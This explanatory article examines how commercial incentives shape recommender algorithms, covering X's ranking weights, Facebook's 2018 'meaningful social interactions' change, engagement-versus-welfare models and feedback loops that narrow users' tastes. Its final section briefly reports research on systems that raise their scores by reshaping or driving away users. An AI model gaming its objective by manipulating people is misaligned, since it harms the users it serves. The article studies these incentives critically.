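# How recommender and platform algorithms harm users when commercial incentives shape them

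## How does a platform decide what each user sees, and who pays for it?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user based on predictions about that user. The items may be posts, videos, songs, products, accounts to follow or advertisements. A service often runs several recommenders, such as one for its home page, one for the column next to a video and one for advertisements.

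Platforms use recommenders because a large platform can hold billions of items, while a user will look at perhaps a few dozen in a sitting. *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, credits these systems with helping people find artists, friends, products and ideas, and with showing them relevant posts instead of spam. Businesses and creators also gain new audiences. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the obvious alternative, a feed with the newest post on top, rewards spam-like posting. A fair account of the harm recommenders do has to weigh it against these benefits.

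### Gathering candidates and predicting actions

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is the best real example. It was the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X released part of the code in 2023, a rebuilt system in January 2026 and, in August 2026, the numbers that system uses to rank posts.

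When a user opens the "For You" feed, X first collects candidate posts from two main sources, according to the documentation for its May 2026 release (X, 2026). Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. One neural network turns the user's characteristics and past behaviour into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for every post. Phoenix then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. The method is crude, but it takes little enough computation to run over an enormous pool. It leaves a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

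A larger model then uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely the user is to take each of a range of actions on each candidate post. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and X adapted it from the Grok model of its sister company xAI. X's documentation lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, following the author, lingering on the post, and four negative ones (tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting). People who have read the later code count more than fifteen. X also says that it has removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant, so relevance now depends on what the model has learned from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

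### Turning predictions into a ranking score

A feed needs one order, so the system has to boil all these probabilities down to a single number, the ranking score. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight X gives it. Suppose there are only two actions, with invented weights of 1 for a like and 15 for a comment. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.075 = 0.175. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. Post B ranks higher, although it is less likely to be liked. If the comment weight fell below 4, Post A would rank higher, even with the model's predictions unchanged. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes estimating the probabilities,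 which is forecasting, from setting the weights, which is a judgement the platform makes.

X has often revised how much weight it gives each kind of engagement. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply had a weight of only 5. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) reproduces the August list. Peter Mick, a commentator who follows each release of the code, reported the early December values in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

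| Predicted action | August 2026 (Foreground Digital) | December 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Replying to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicking | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
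| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. A claim that spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore a misreading. According to a comment in the code, the weights also correct for how common an action is. People rarely report posts, so the predicted probability of a report is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score. This means a high weight doesn't reliably show how much X values an action. The negative weights still have a considerable effect. At the December values, a predicted 0.13% chance of "not interested" cancels out a predicted 10% chance of a like.

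Li and Gao stress that because the formula adds up the predicted actions, any one of them can stand in for any other. A post that hardly anyone would answer can still reach the top on likes and reposts alone. X has also begun to guard against authors who game the formula. According to Mick, it now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and X says that predicted replies no longer count towards the rank of a post with the reply label. Mick could not confirm that this penalty is live because one switch is missing from the public code.

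X is still changing its list of predictions. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether a user reads to the end, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported.

### Adjustments, filters and advertisements

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments X makes between computing the weighted sum and setting the final order of posts. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep only 75% of their score. To stop one prolific author from filling the feed, X multiplies the score of that author's later posts by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts already ranked above. The second post thus keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, and the multiplier never falls below 0.25. X also occasionally moves a new post from a small account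 up to around sixteenth place to learn how people respond to it. Finally, it spreads out similar posts.

X then picks 50 posts and shows 35 of them. The extra posts leave room for a second round of filtering, which removes spam, violence and other content that X restricts. The rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and 26 of the checks apply only to them. X accepts more false alarms on these posts because a mistake hides something the user never asked for, rather than something from an account they chose to follow. Along with the August code, X began testing a tool that shows some users which labels limit the reach of their posts, according to Social Media Today.

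Platforms add advertisements last. A separate system chooses them, on most platforms through an auction among advertisers, which fraudulent sellers can exploit. X's code sorts the ranked posts into those that are "brand-safe" and those that are not, and places advertisements only next to the safe ones. To do this, it may move ordinary posts up or down after ranking them, so advertisers' preference for brand-safe posts can override the order based on the user's predicted behaviour.

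Outsiders can only partly verify this picture. In January 2026 John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the published code "redacted". The August release answered part of that criticism by supplying weights for the new system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the previous system, as X had published it in 2025, and found 13 places where running code depended on something X had withheld, including all 30 ranking weights. Bekavac and Mayer also point out that outsiders cannot confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs, and the August release does not change this.

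### Testing changes on users

Platforms settle most design questions by experiment. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to two groups and gives only one group the new version. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the change. Platforms run these tests constantly. Bekavac and Mayer note that X's settings can differ between experimental groups, so two people may be using differently tuned feeds on the same day.

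*X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case at TikTok. Engineers built a new way of finding candidate videos in one category and tested it on live users in two successive launches. Engagement with that category rose by 4.1484%, and engagement across the app rose by 0.0111%, or about one extra unit for every 9,000. No individual user would notice the app-wide increase, but the engineers reported it as a significant gain. A company that ships many such changes, each chosen because it raised engagement, can change its app substantially in one direction without anyone having decided that it should.

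The result therefore depends on which metric the test uses. Moehring and colleagues, a working group of academics and people with industry experience, report that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. They propose that platforms also keep holdout groups of users who do not receive a change for twelve months or more, so that slow effects have time to appear. X's code can withhold a fixed share of post-and-viewer pairs from the feed for experiments, but the default share is zero.

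### Who pays, and what the payment rewards

Most social networks charge users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers. Advertising revenue is the number of users, times the hours each spends, times the advertisements shown per hour, times the average price per advertisement. If the other three stay the same, more hours bring in more revenue. More hours also produce more data on what people respond to, which improves the targeting of advertisements and raises what advertisers will pay. Moehring and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle. They cite reporting that TikTok steers its recommender by two main measures, time spent and retention (whether users come back).

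A marketplace that takes a commission earns when somebody buys, so it gains from predicting purchases and from steering buyers towards more expensive goods or sellers who pay a higher rate. The risk of refunds and lost customers weakens the incentive to steer. Subscription services such as Netflix or Spotify depend on renewals. An extra hour of use earns them nothing directly, so people often regard subscription as the healthier model. But someone who has stopped using the service is likely to cancel, which gives it a reason to track hours anyway, and a subscriber who forgets to cancel keeps paying while costing the service almost nothing. Many mobile games are free to play and sell virtual goods, so their revenue depends on player spending, much of which can come from a small minority.

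Few companies use only one business model, and the mix can affect how posts are ranked. X sells both advertisements and a Premium subscription, which comes with a blue checkmark. Bekavac and Mayer found that in X's 2023 code, the checkmark multiplied an author's score by 4 for viewers who followed that author and by 2 for those who did not. The explicit boost no longer runs in the 2025 version, but the checkmark remained an input to the ranking model, and outsiders cannot see its effect.

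Apart from such cases, the formula seldom includes money directly. None of the weights in the August list is a price or a revenue forecast. Commercial pressure instead influences which actions platforms choose to predict, how they weight them and which test results they count as success. Some of that pressure can benefit users. Between August and December, X raised the penalty for "not interested" by more than a quarter, as one would expect of a company that loses money when annoyed people leave.

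### What counts as harm

User welfare means how well off a user is by their own considered judgement, not by what they click. A recommender harms a user when it leaves them worse off in that sense than a workable alternative would have, whether through another ranking, another design or less use of the service. Lost sleep may count as harm, and so may money spent on a product that a neutral ranking would have placed lower. A dull evening of scrolling does not count if the person would have been just as bored without it. The definition works less well for young children, whose considered judgement is still forming, so parents or doctors have to judge for them.

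Moehring and colleagues separate harm caused by a particular item, such as a video encouraging self-harm, from harm caused by overall use, when someone loses sleep or peace of mind even though no single item is objectionable. They also list harmful contacts that a recommender suggests and private material that it spreads.

A company's responsibility for harm depends on what it knew and wanted. In the mildest case, the harm is an unintended side effect. For example, engineers might promote posts that draw comments, hoping for livelier conversation, when quarrels draw the most comments. The company is more responsible if it learns of the effect and leaves the design alone because fixing it would reduce revenue. Deliberate exploitation is more serious still, because the company makes money from the user's weakness. An example would be a game that identifies players who spend impulsively and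 times its offers for when they are most vulnerable.

The same ranking formula could produce any of the three, so an outside test that detects harm cannot by itself distinguish between them. That requires evidence from inside the company, such as a note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, published in 2018. Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's research suggested people engage more with posts the closer these come to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called the pattern natural; Moehring and colleagues reply that the platform's own design helps to produce it. Either way, the note shows that the company knew about the pattern. Showing that it tolerated the harm for revenue would also require evidence of which remedies it considered, what it expected them to cost and why it rejected them.

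## Why would maximising engagement harm the people who engage?

Maximising engagement can harm users for two reasons. A platform may misread its users by treating what they do as evidence of what they want. For example, it may assume that a feed is better if it gets someone to watch twelve videos instead of ten, because people presumably prefer what they watch to whatever else was on offer. Or the platform may understand what its users want but earn more by acting against their wishes. Better measurement can correct a misreading, but it won't help much if the company profits from the harm.

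### How a well-meaning platform goes wrong

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, deliberately study a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. They compare it to the host of a party where a guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps, and so refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

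They treat each user as two decision-makers. System 2 is deliberate and looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's own. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The user works through a stream of posts or videos, and four quantities determine how the visit goes:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have got from the same time elsewhere.
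- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The part that system 2 wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. After that, system 1 keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no value and cost W apiece in lost time. The expected session length, E[T], and the expected welfare, E[S], are therefore:

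E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second line comes out negative, system 2 does not open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

In an invented example where W = 1, v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.9, the user wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. The outcome then depends on how hard the feed is to leave.

| p | Items per visit | User welfare |
|---|---|---|
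| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Suppose the platform switches on autoplay and p rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The average session grows from 11 items to 14, while welfare falls from 4 to 1. Now suppose the platform instead leaves p at 0.5 and finds material that interests system 2 for 13 items rather than 10. The average session is again 14 items, but welfare rises to 5.5. An A/B test that records only session length gives the same result for both changes.

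As the platform raises p, engagement climbs steadily until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the setting that maximises engagement gives the user zero welfare, leaving them no better off than without the app.

Raising engagement can also raise welfare, up to a point. If moreish content is also better content, so that v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p, welfare in this example rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then starts to fall. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They also show that maximising engagement can fail people who aren't acting on impulse, because a long series of instructional videos can take up more of a person's time than one short video that answers the question.

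This theoretical model leaves out habits, which can change how users respond over time. It also assumes that people know, before they open the app, what a visit will be worth to them on average. That assumption makes the platform look less harmful, because people who judge correctly would not keep making visits that leave them worse off. The only harm in the model is therefore that people get a worse feed than they could have. Someone who underestimates how long they will scroll could end up worse off than if they had not opened the app.

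Users can try to correct the algorithm by refusing what they don't want, but this takes discipline. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives a condition for success, using the example of a music service with autoplay. Suppose lively tracks keep a listener for ten songs on average, while calm tracks, which are better for working, keep them for four. If the listener accepts lively tracks half the time, the service still averages five songs per offer, compared with four for calm tracks. The listener has to refuse lively tracks more than 60% of the time before the algorithm does better by offering calm ones.

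### Goodhart's law and "functional misalignment"

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, partly because of selection. Viewing time may track value quite well across ordinary videos, but a recommender searches an enormous pool for the videos with the highest predicted viewing time. Many of these will hold attention for some other reason, such as a drawn-out build-up to a disappointing ending.

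In a 2020 internal analysis, Facebook found that users were less likely than average to call posts with very high reach "good for the world" and more likely to call them bad, especially for the top 1–2% of posts by reach (cited in Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*).

The other reason is that people adapt their behaviour to what the algorithm rewards. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook once counted a comment as 15 likes, even if it was only a full stop, and that people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

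Still, a feed without engagement ranking can be worse. When researchers gave Facebook users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. Cunningham and colleagues caution that Facebook's normal ranking also included quality signals, so engagement ranking alone may not explain the difference.

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that behaviour is a skewed measure of what people want, even before algorithms optimise for it. Lerman defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimise for and what people want, need or value. The misalignment is "functional" because the software works as designed.

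Lerman proposes three mechanisms. First, quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered ones, so a system trained on behaviour mostly learns to provoke them. Second, its recommendations shape the behaviour it learns from next, which increases the skew towards these reactions. Third, the effects add up across millions of users to outcomes nobody chose, such as polarisation. More data on clicks, or more accurate predictions of them, would therefore not correct this skew and might worsen it. Publishing the algorithm would not be enough either, because people can still get hooked on a feed when they understand how it works.

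Lerman offers no new data and bases the claim that impulsive reactions are easier to predict more on general psychology than on measurements from platforms. The claim is also broader than that of Kleinberg and colleagues, whose results depend on the content. Behavioural data can also reflect deliberate choices. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop where people from seven large platforms reported that actions requiring more time, effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for whether users keep coming back. A platform can therefore misread its users somewhat less by choosing which behaviour to count.

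### When the platform gains from the harm

The worked example has so far assumed that the platform means well. Now suppose that it knows both columns of the table and shows one advertisement per item. Autoplay is then profitable, because it raises sales from 11 advertisements per visit to 14. If the platform charged users for each visit instead, autoplay would reduce its revenue, because it could charge no more than the visit was worth to the user, and autoplay would cut that value from 4 to 1.

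Advertising alone does not explain why users put up with it. Cooper and Arnao, two researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, blame weak competition. A large platform attracts more users because their friends are already there, and more users bring more advertisers and more data. People may then stay even if they prefer a rival's design, which economists call lock-in. Because the platform charges users nothing, it concentrates on what advertisers will pay for. In the model, poor alternatives mean a lower W. If W in the example falls from 1 to 0.8, the user will tolerate 8.75 unwanted items per visit before quitting, up from 5.

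Short deadlines can make a harmful design look profitable even when it loses money in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues report that the experiments behind launch decisions typically run for one or two weeks, and that teams work towards goals over six to twelve months. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks. A team judged at that point would have had reason to drop the change, but after three months viewing time had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group.

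Facebook ran the reverse experiment when it removed some quality safeguards from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

Investors add to the pressure. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has warned them for years that falling engagement could damage its revenue. In February 2022 it lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value on reports of its first ever fall in active users, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Such reactions give managers good reason to protect the next quarter's figures.

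George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, told a court in Oakland, California, in 2026 that the team wanted "take a break" reminders switched on by default for younger teenagers. He said management refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports that Meta made the reminders the default for teenagers after it launched separate teen accounts in 2024. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected that the states' lawyer was singling out one safety feature among many.

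Meta and those suing it disagree about how far the company still aims to increase the time people spend on its platforms. The states suing it in Oakland produced a 2016 email that called "teen time spent" Instagram's overall company goal, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. At an earlier trial in Los Angeles, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged past goals for time spent but said the company had replaced them with a focus on usefulness. The plaintiff's lawyer then showed the jury later "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, the Daily Journal reported. Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's account of them. The milestones may have been projections rather than targets, so they do not prove on their own that Meta kept its old goals.

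### Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-documented ranking change began at least partly as an attempt to correct a misreading of what benefited users. In January 2018 the company announced that it would make its main feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation", as Mosseri, who ran the feed at the time, put it in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018). Zuckerberg cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and expected time on Facebook to fall. Early that year he told investors that changes to the service had already cut that time by roughly 50 million hours a day, according to Nieman Lab.

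The company also had a less public motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a substantial comment, message or reshare. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those adjustments, four substantial comments (120 points) outweighed 100 likes, whether the commenters were delighted or furious.

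The change did what Facebook wanted commercially. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on the platform, as predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

The evidence on how users felt is mixed. In repeated surveys that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test in which the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. They also cite a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users kept off it for six months. These results are not evidence that the change made the average user miserable.

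Facebook's staff worried mainly about the kind of post that now did well. Data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Publishers and political parties told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded outrage, though publishers who had lost traffic also had a commercial reason to complain. Finding out whether such posts made readers angrier requires experiments.

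One of several fixes staff proposed was to reduce "downstream MSI", the extra credit a post received if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this credit for political and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it. Her memo of a meeting with Zuckerberg records that he was open to a test, but adds: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is a subordinate's summary of one meeting, but it indicates that concern about MSI kept the change from a wider launch.

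The commercial motive is less clear in the dispute over the "angry" emoji. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook counted it as five likes from 2017 and as four from 2018. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, but Facebook rejected proposals to lower the emoji's weight that year. One employee later gave a non-commercial reason, saying that "the voice of caution won out" against treating some emotions differently from others.

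In 2020 Facebook cut the weight to 1.5 and then, in September, to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity did not change, so this fix, at least, did not involve the feared trade-off between safety and engagement.

Facebook defended the 2018 change when the documents became public. It told FOX Business that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative. It also denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions", pointing out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. Facebook's own data scientists had made a much narrower accusation. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that Facebook employed a team to limit the damage.

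In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive topics the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits, conceding much of the staff's argument.

### Would unhappy users leave?

If a feed makes people miserable, they can stop using it, and the company loses money. A Facebook employee made this argument in a 2018 training video, saying that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". Mosseri told the Los Angeles court that profiting at the expense of people's well-being is "not good for the company, over the long run" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). Zuckerberg testified to a "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable to them.

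The YouTube and Facebook experiments with quality signals partly support this, since users did eventually use the service less when it showed them worse material. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe generally believed that many quality signals improve long-term retention. However, the evidence is limited. The two-year Facebook result comes second-hand from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for its size.

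Engagement ranking also retains users better than the simplest alternative, a chronological feed. In the 2020 experiments, a mostly chronological feed reduced average time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Several platforms told the workshop that users with such feeds also returned less often, and that the difference lasted for months or years.

Perhaps these people missed a better product, or perhaps they had found the ranked feed harder to stop using. Returning to an app is also behaviour, so it can mislead a platform just as clicking can. A Facebook employee who asked "Is Ranking Good?" in a 2018 presentation acknowledged that usage falls immediately wherever the company switches ranking off, but argued that ranking had made friendships on the site shallower and discouraged personal posts. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

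Even a user with perfect judgment will keep returning to a feed that is much worse than it could be. In the worked example, the person whose welfare has fallen from 4 to 1 still gains from each visit, and so has no reason to quit. Even if some other users leave, autoplay still raises revenue as long as the platform loses less than 21% of its visits, because users see 14 advertisements per visit instead of 11. The risk of losing users therefore limits how bad a feed can get, but the feed may still be far worse than the one users would choose. This risk is an even weaker limit when people use feeds longer than they want to, because their visits do not reliably show what they prefer.

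How tight the limit is depends on the alternatives, and a court has rejected part of the market-power argument. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accused Meta of monopolising "personal social networking", but on 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved this. According to the law firm Steptoe, Boasberg found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had developed "nearly identical" features and that users treat TikTok and YouTube as alternatives to Meta's apps. According to another law firm, Kellogg Hansen (2025), the evidence included field experiments, outages and India's ban on TikTok, all of which showed people moving between the services. The FTC has asked an appeals court to review the decision, according to Briefly's *FTC says it will appeal Meta antitrust loss*.

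If people switch this readily, lock-in is weaker than Cooper and Arnao suggest. But the services they switch between mostly make money in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports that representatives of Reddit, X, TikTok and Pinterest testified about how they compete with Meta for users' time and attention, and so for advertising. This competition can push each company to get better at holding users' attention.

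Cooper and Arnao say much the same about TikTok, whose success led YouTube and Instagram to copy its style of feed while continuing to maximise engagement. A rival with a less compelling feed would show each user fewer advertisements, so it would have to win enough users to make up the difference. Cooper and Arnao expect stronger competition to reward better-designed feeds, but they base this on economic reasoning, not measurements.

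## How do a user and a recommender change each other over time?

A recommender learns what people like from behaviour that its earlier recommendations helped to produce. Users can't click on posts they never see, so the data contain little evidence of their interest in topics the feed rarely shows, however much they might enjoy them. This creates a feedback loop, in which an algorithm's output changes the data it learns from next. The loop can mislead a platform about a user whose tastes stay the same, and it can also change those tastes. Creators add another loop by making more of whatever the feed rewards.

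### How a small difference takes over a feed

In each round of the loop, the feed shows the user some items, the user responds, the platform retrains its model on the responses, and the retrained model chooses what to show next.

Suppose a feed contains only football and cooking, in equal shares. The user clicks on 12% of the football posts and 10% of the cooking posts. After each round, the platform gives each topic a share of the feed in proportion to the clicks it has just received. If the first round has 1,000 posts, football gets 60 clicks and cooking gets 50, so football's share rises to 60/110, or 54.5%. In the next round football has both a higher click rate and more posts to click on, and its share rises to 59%. The odds of football against cooking grow by 12/10 = 1.2 every round:

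football's share after n rounds = 1.2ⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + 1)

Football fills about 86% of the feed after 10 rounds and 97% after 20, even though the user's taste never changes. Someone who likes cooking nearly as much as football ends up seeing almost no cooking. The platform gains little, because the average click rate rises only from 11% to just under 12%.

The platform errs by counting clicks without accounting for how often the feed showed each topic. If it divided clicks by posts shown, it would get the same 12% and 10% every time, and football's share would stay at 54.5%. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) develops this kind of correction. In its example, a toy film recommender learns from its own past recommendations and wrongly infers that two users have the same preferences. The paper proposes estimating how a recommendation affects a user's rating,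 rather than treating the ratings the system happened to collect as a fair sample.

### When exposure changes taste

People often come to like what they see more of. A person who keeps seeing football learns the players' names and starts to care who wins. When recommendations cause such a change in what a user wants, it is called a preference shift.

To add this effect to the example, suppose that after each round, a topic's click rate rises by 0.01 percentage points for every percentage point its share of the feed was above half, and falls by the same amount for every point below half. If a topic filled the whole feed, its click rate would rise by half a percentage point per round.

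| Rounds | Football's share, fixed taste | Football's share, moving taste | Click rates with moving taste (football / cooking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 12% / 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 73% | 12.5% / 9.5% |
| 10 | 86% | 95% | 14.1% / 7.9% |
| 20 | 97% | over 99.9% | 19.0% / 3.0% |

The feed narrows faster. More importantly, dividing clicks by posts shown no longer solves the problem. It slows the drift, but football still reaches about 61% after 20 rounds and keeps rising, because the platform is now correctly measuring a taste it helped to create. Going back to equal shares after ten rounds wouldn't undo the change either, because football's odds would now grow by about 1.8 in the next round instead of 1.2.

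The platform also gains much more. With fixed tastes the average click rate could never exceed 12%, but here it reaches 19%.

It is also harder to say whether the user is worse off. By the end, this person really prefers football and might say so on reflection, but at the start they might have objected to losing their interest in cooking. Defining welfare by considered judgement doesn't settle which of the two judgements should count.

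### What the formal models prove

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates feedback loops with 100 users whose tastes never change. Each user chooses one item per step and never repeats a choice, and ten new items arrive at every step. Users have a good but imperfect idea of what they will enjoy, and they favour items near the top of the recommended list.

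Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with one that makes random suggestions and an ideal one that knows everybody's true preferences. They trained each system either once at the halfway point or at every step. To measure overlap, they paired each user with the user the system considered most similar, and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two people have each watched 50 films and have 20 in common, the overlap is 20/80, or 0.25.

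People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so overlap is a concern only where it exceeds the overlap under ideal recommendations. When the systems trained only once, overlap rose slightly above that level and then fell back. When they retrained at every step, all four ordinary recommenders made users' choices more alike than the ideal system did, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. Users who benefited less from the system also tended to be those whose choices had converged most with their neighbours'. People with unusual tastes may therefore be harmed more, which an average across all users would not show.

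Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes move. They represent a user's interest in an item or category as a number that is positive for liking and negative for dislike. They call the process degenerate if interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. In the simplest version, interest μ changes by a fixed rule each time the feed shows the item:

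μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

If k is positive, interest reinforces itself. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings. After twenty, it reaches 6.7, and a dislike of −1 deepens to −6.7. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k regardless of where it started.

Jiang and colleagues also prove two theorems for cases where a user's interest in an item changes partly at random. Both assume that the feed keeps showing the item forever.

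- **Weak degeneracy.** Suppose there is a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Then interest will, with certainty, sooner or later stray beyond any limit, though it may come back.
- **Strong degeneracy.** Suppose also that each step is limited in size, that a strong enough interest rises on average by more than some fixed amount, and that a strong enough dislike deepens in the same way. Then interest goes to one extreme or the other and stays there.

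Jiang and colleagues' description of these conditions as mild needs qualifying. Even a random walk with no reinforcement satisfies the conditions for weak degeneracy, so little about recommenders in particular follows from that theorem. The strong version assumes that liking leads to more liking, which is what one would want to establish about real users.

Their simulations are more informative about design. In each one, a recommender showed a simulated user five items at a time from a set of 100, for 5,000 steps, and each click or non-click slightly shifted the user's interests. A recommender that knew those interests perfectly drove them to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn them by trial and error, and random recommendations were slowest. Better prediction can therefore speed up the loop, because an accurate system shows the user items they already like from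 the start and reinforces those interests.

### Why planning ahead can make it pay to change the user

In the football example, the platform reacts only to the last round's clicks, and any change in taste is a by-product. For a system designed to maximize total engagement over weeks or months, changing the user can be a way to reach that target. Engineers build such systems with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which lead to the most reward over time. If the reward is clicks, and some kinds of user click more reliably than others, the program can earn more reward by turning people into those kinds of user, even if nobody intended it to.

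*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the general problem that a system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by making its users more predictable, as well as by predicting better. It can do this by changing what users like or by driving away those who are hard to predict. The paper defines an incentive as existing whenever some behaviour would raise the score. The incentive stays hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn that behaviour.

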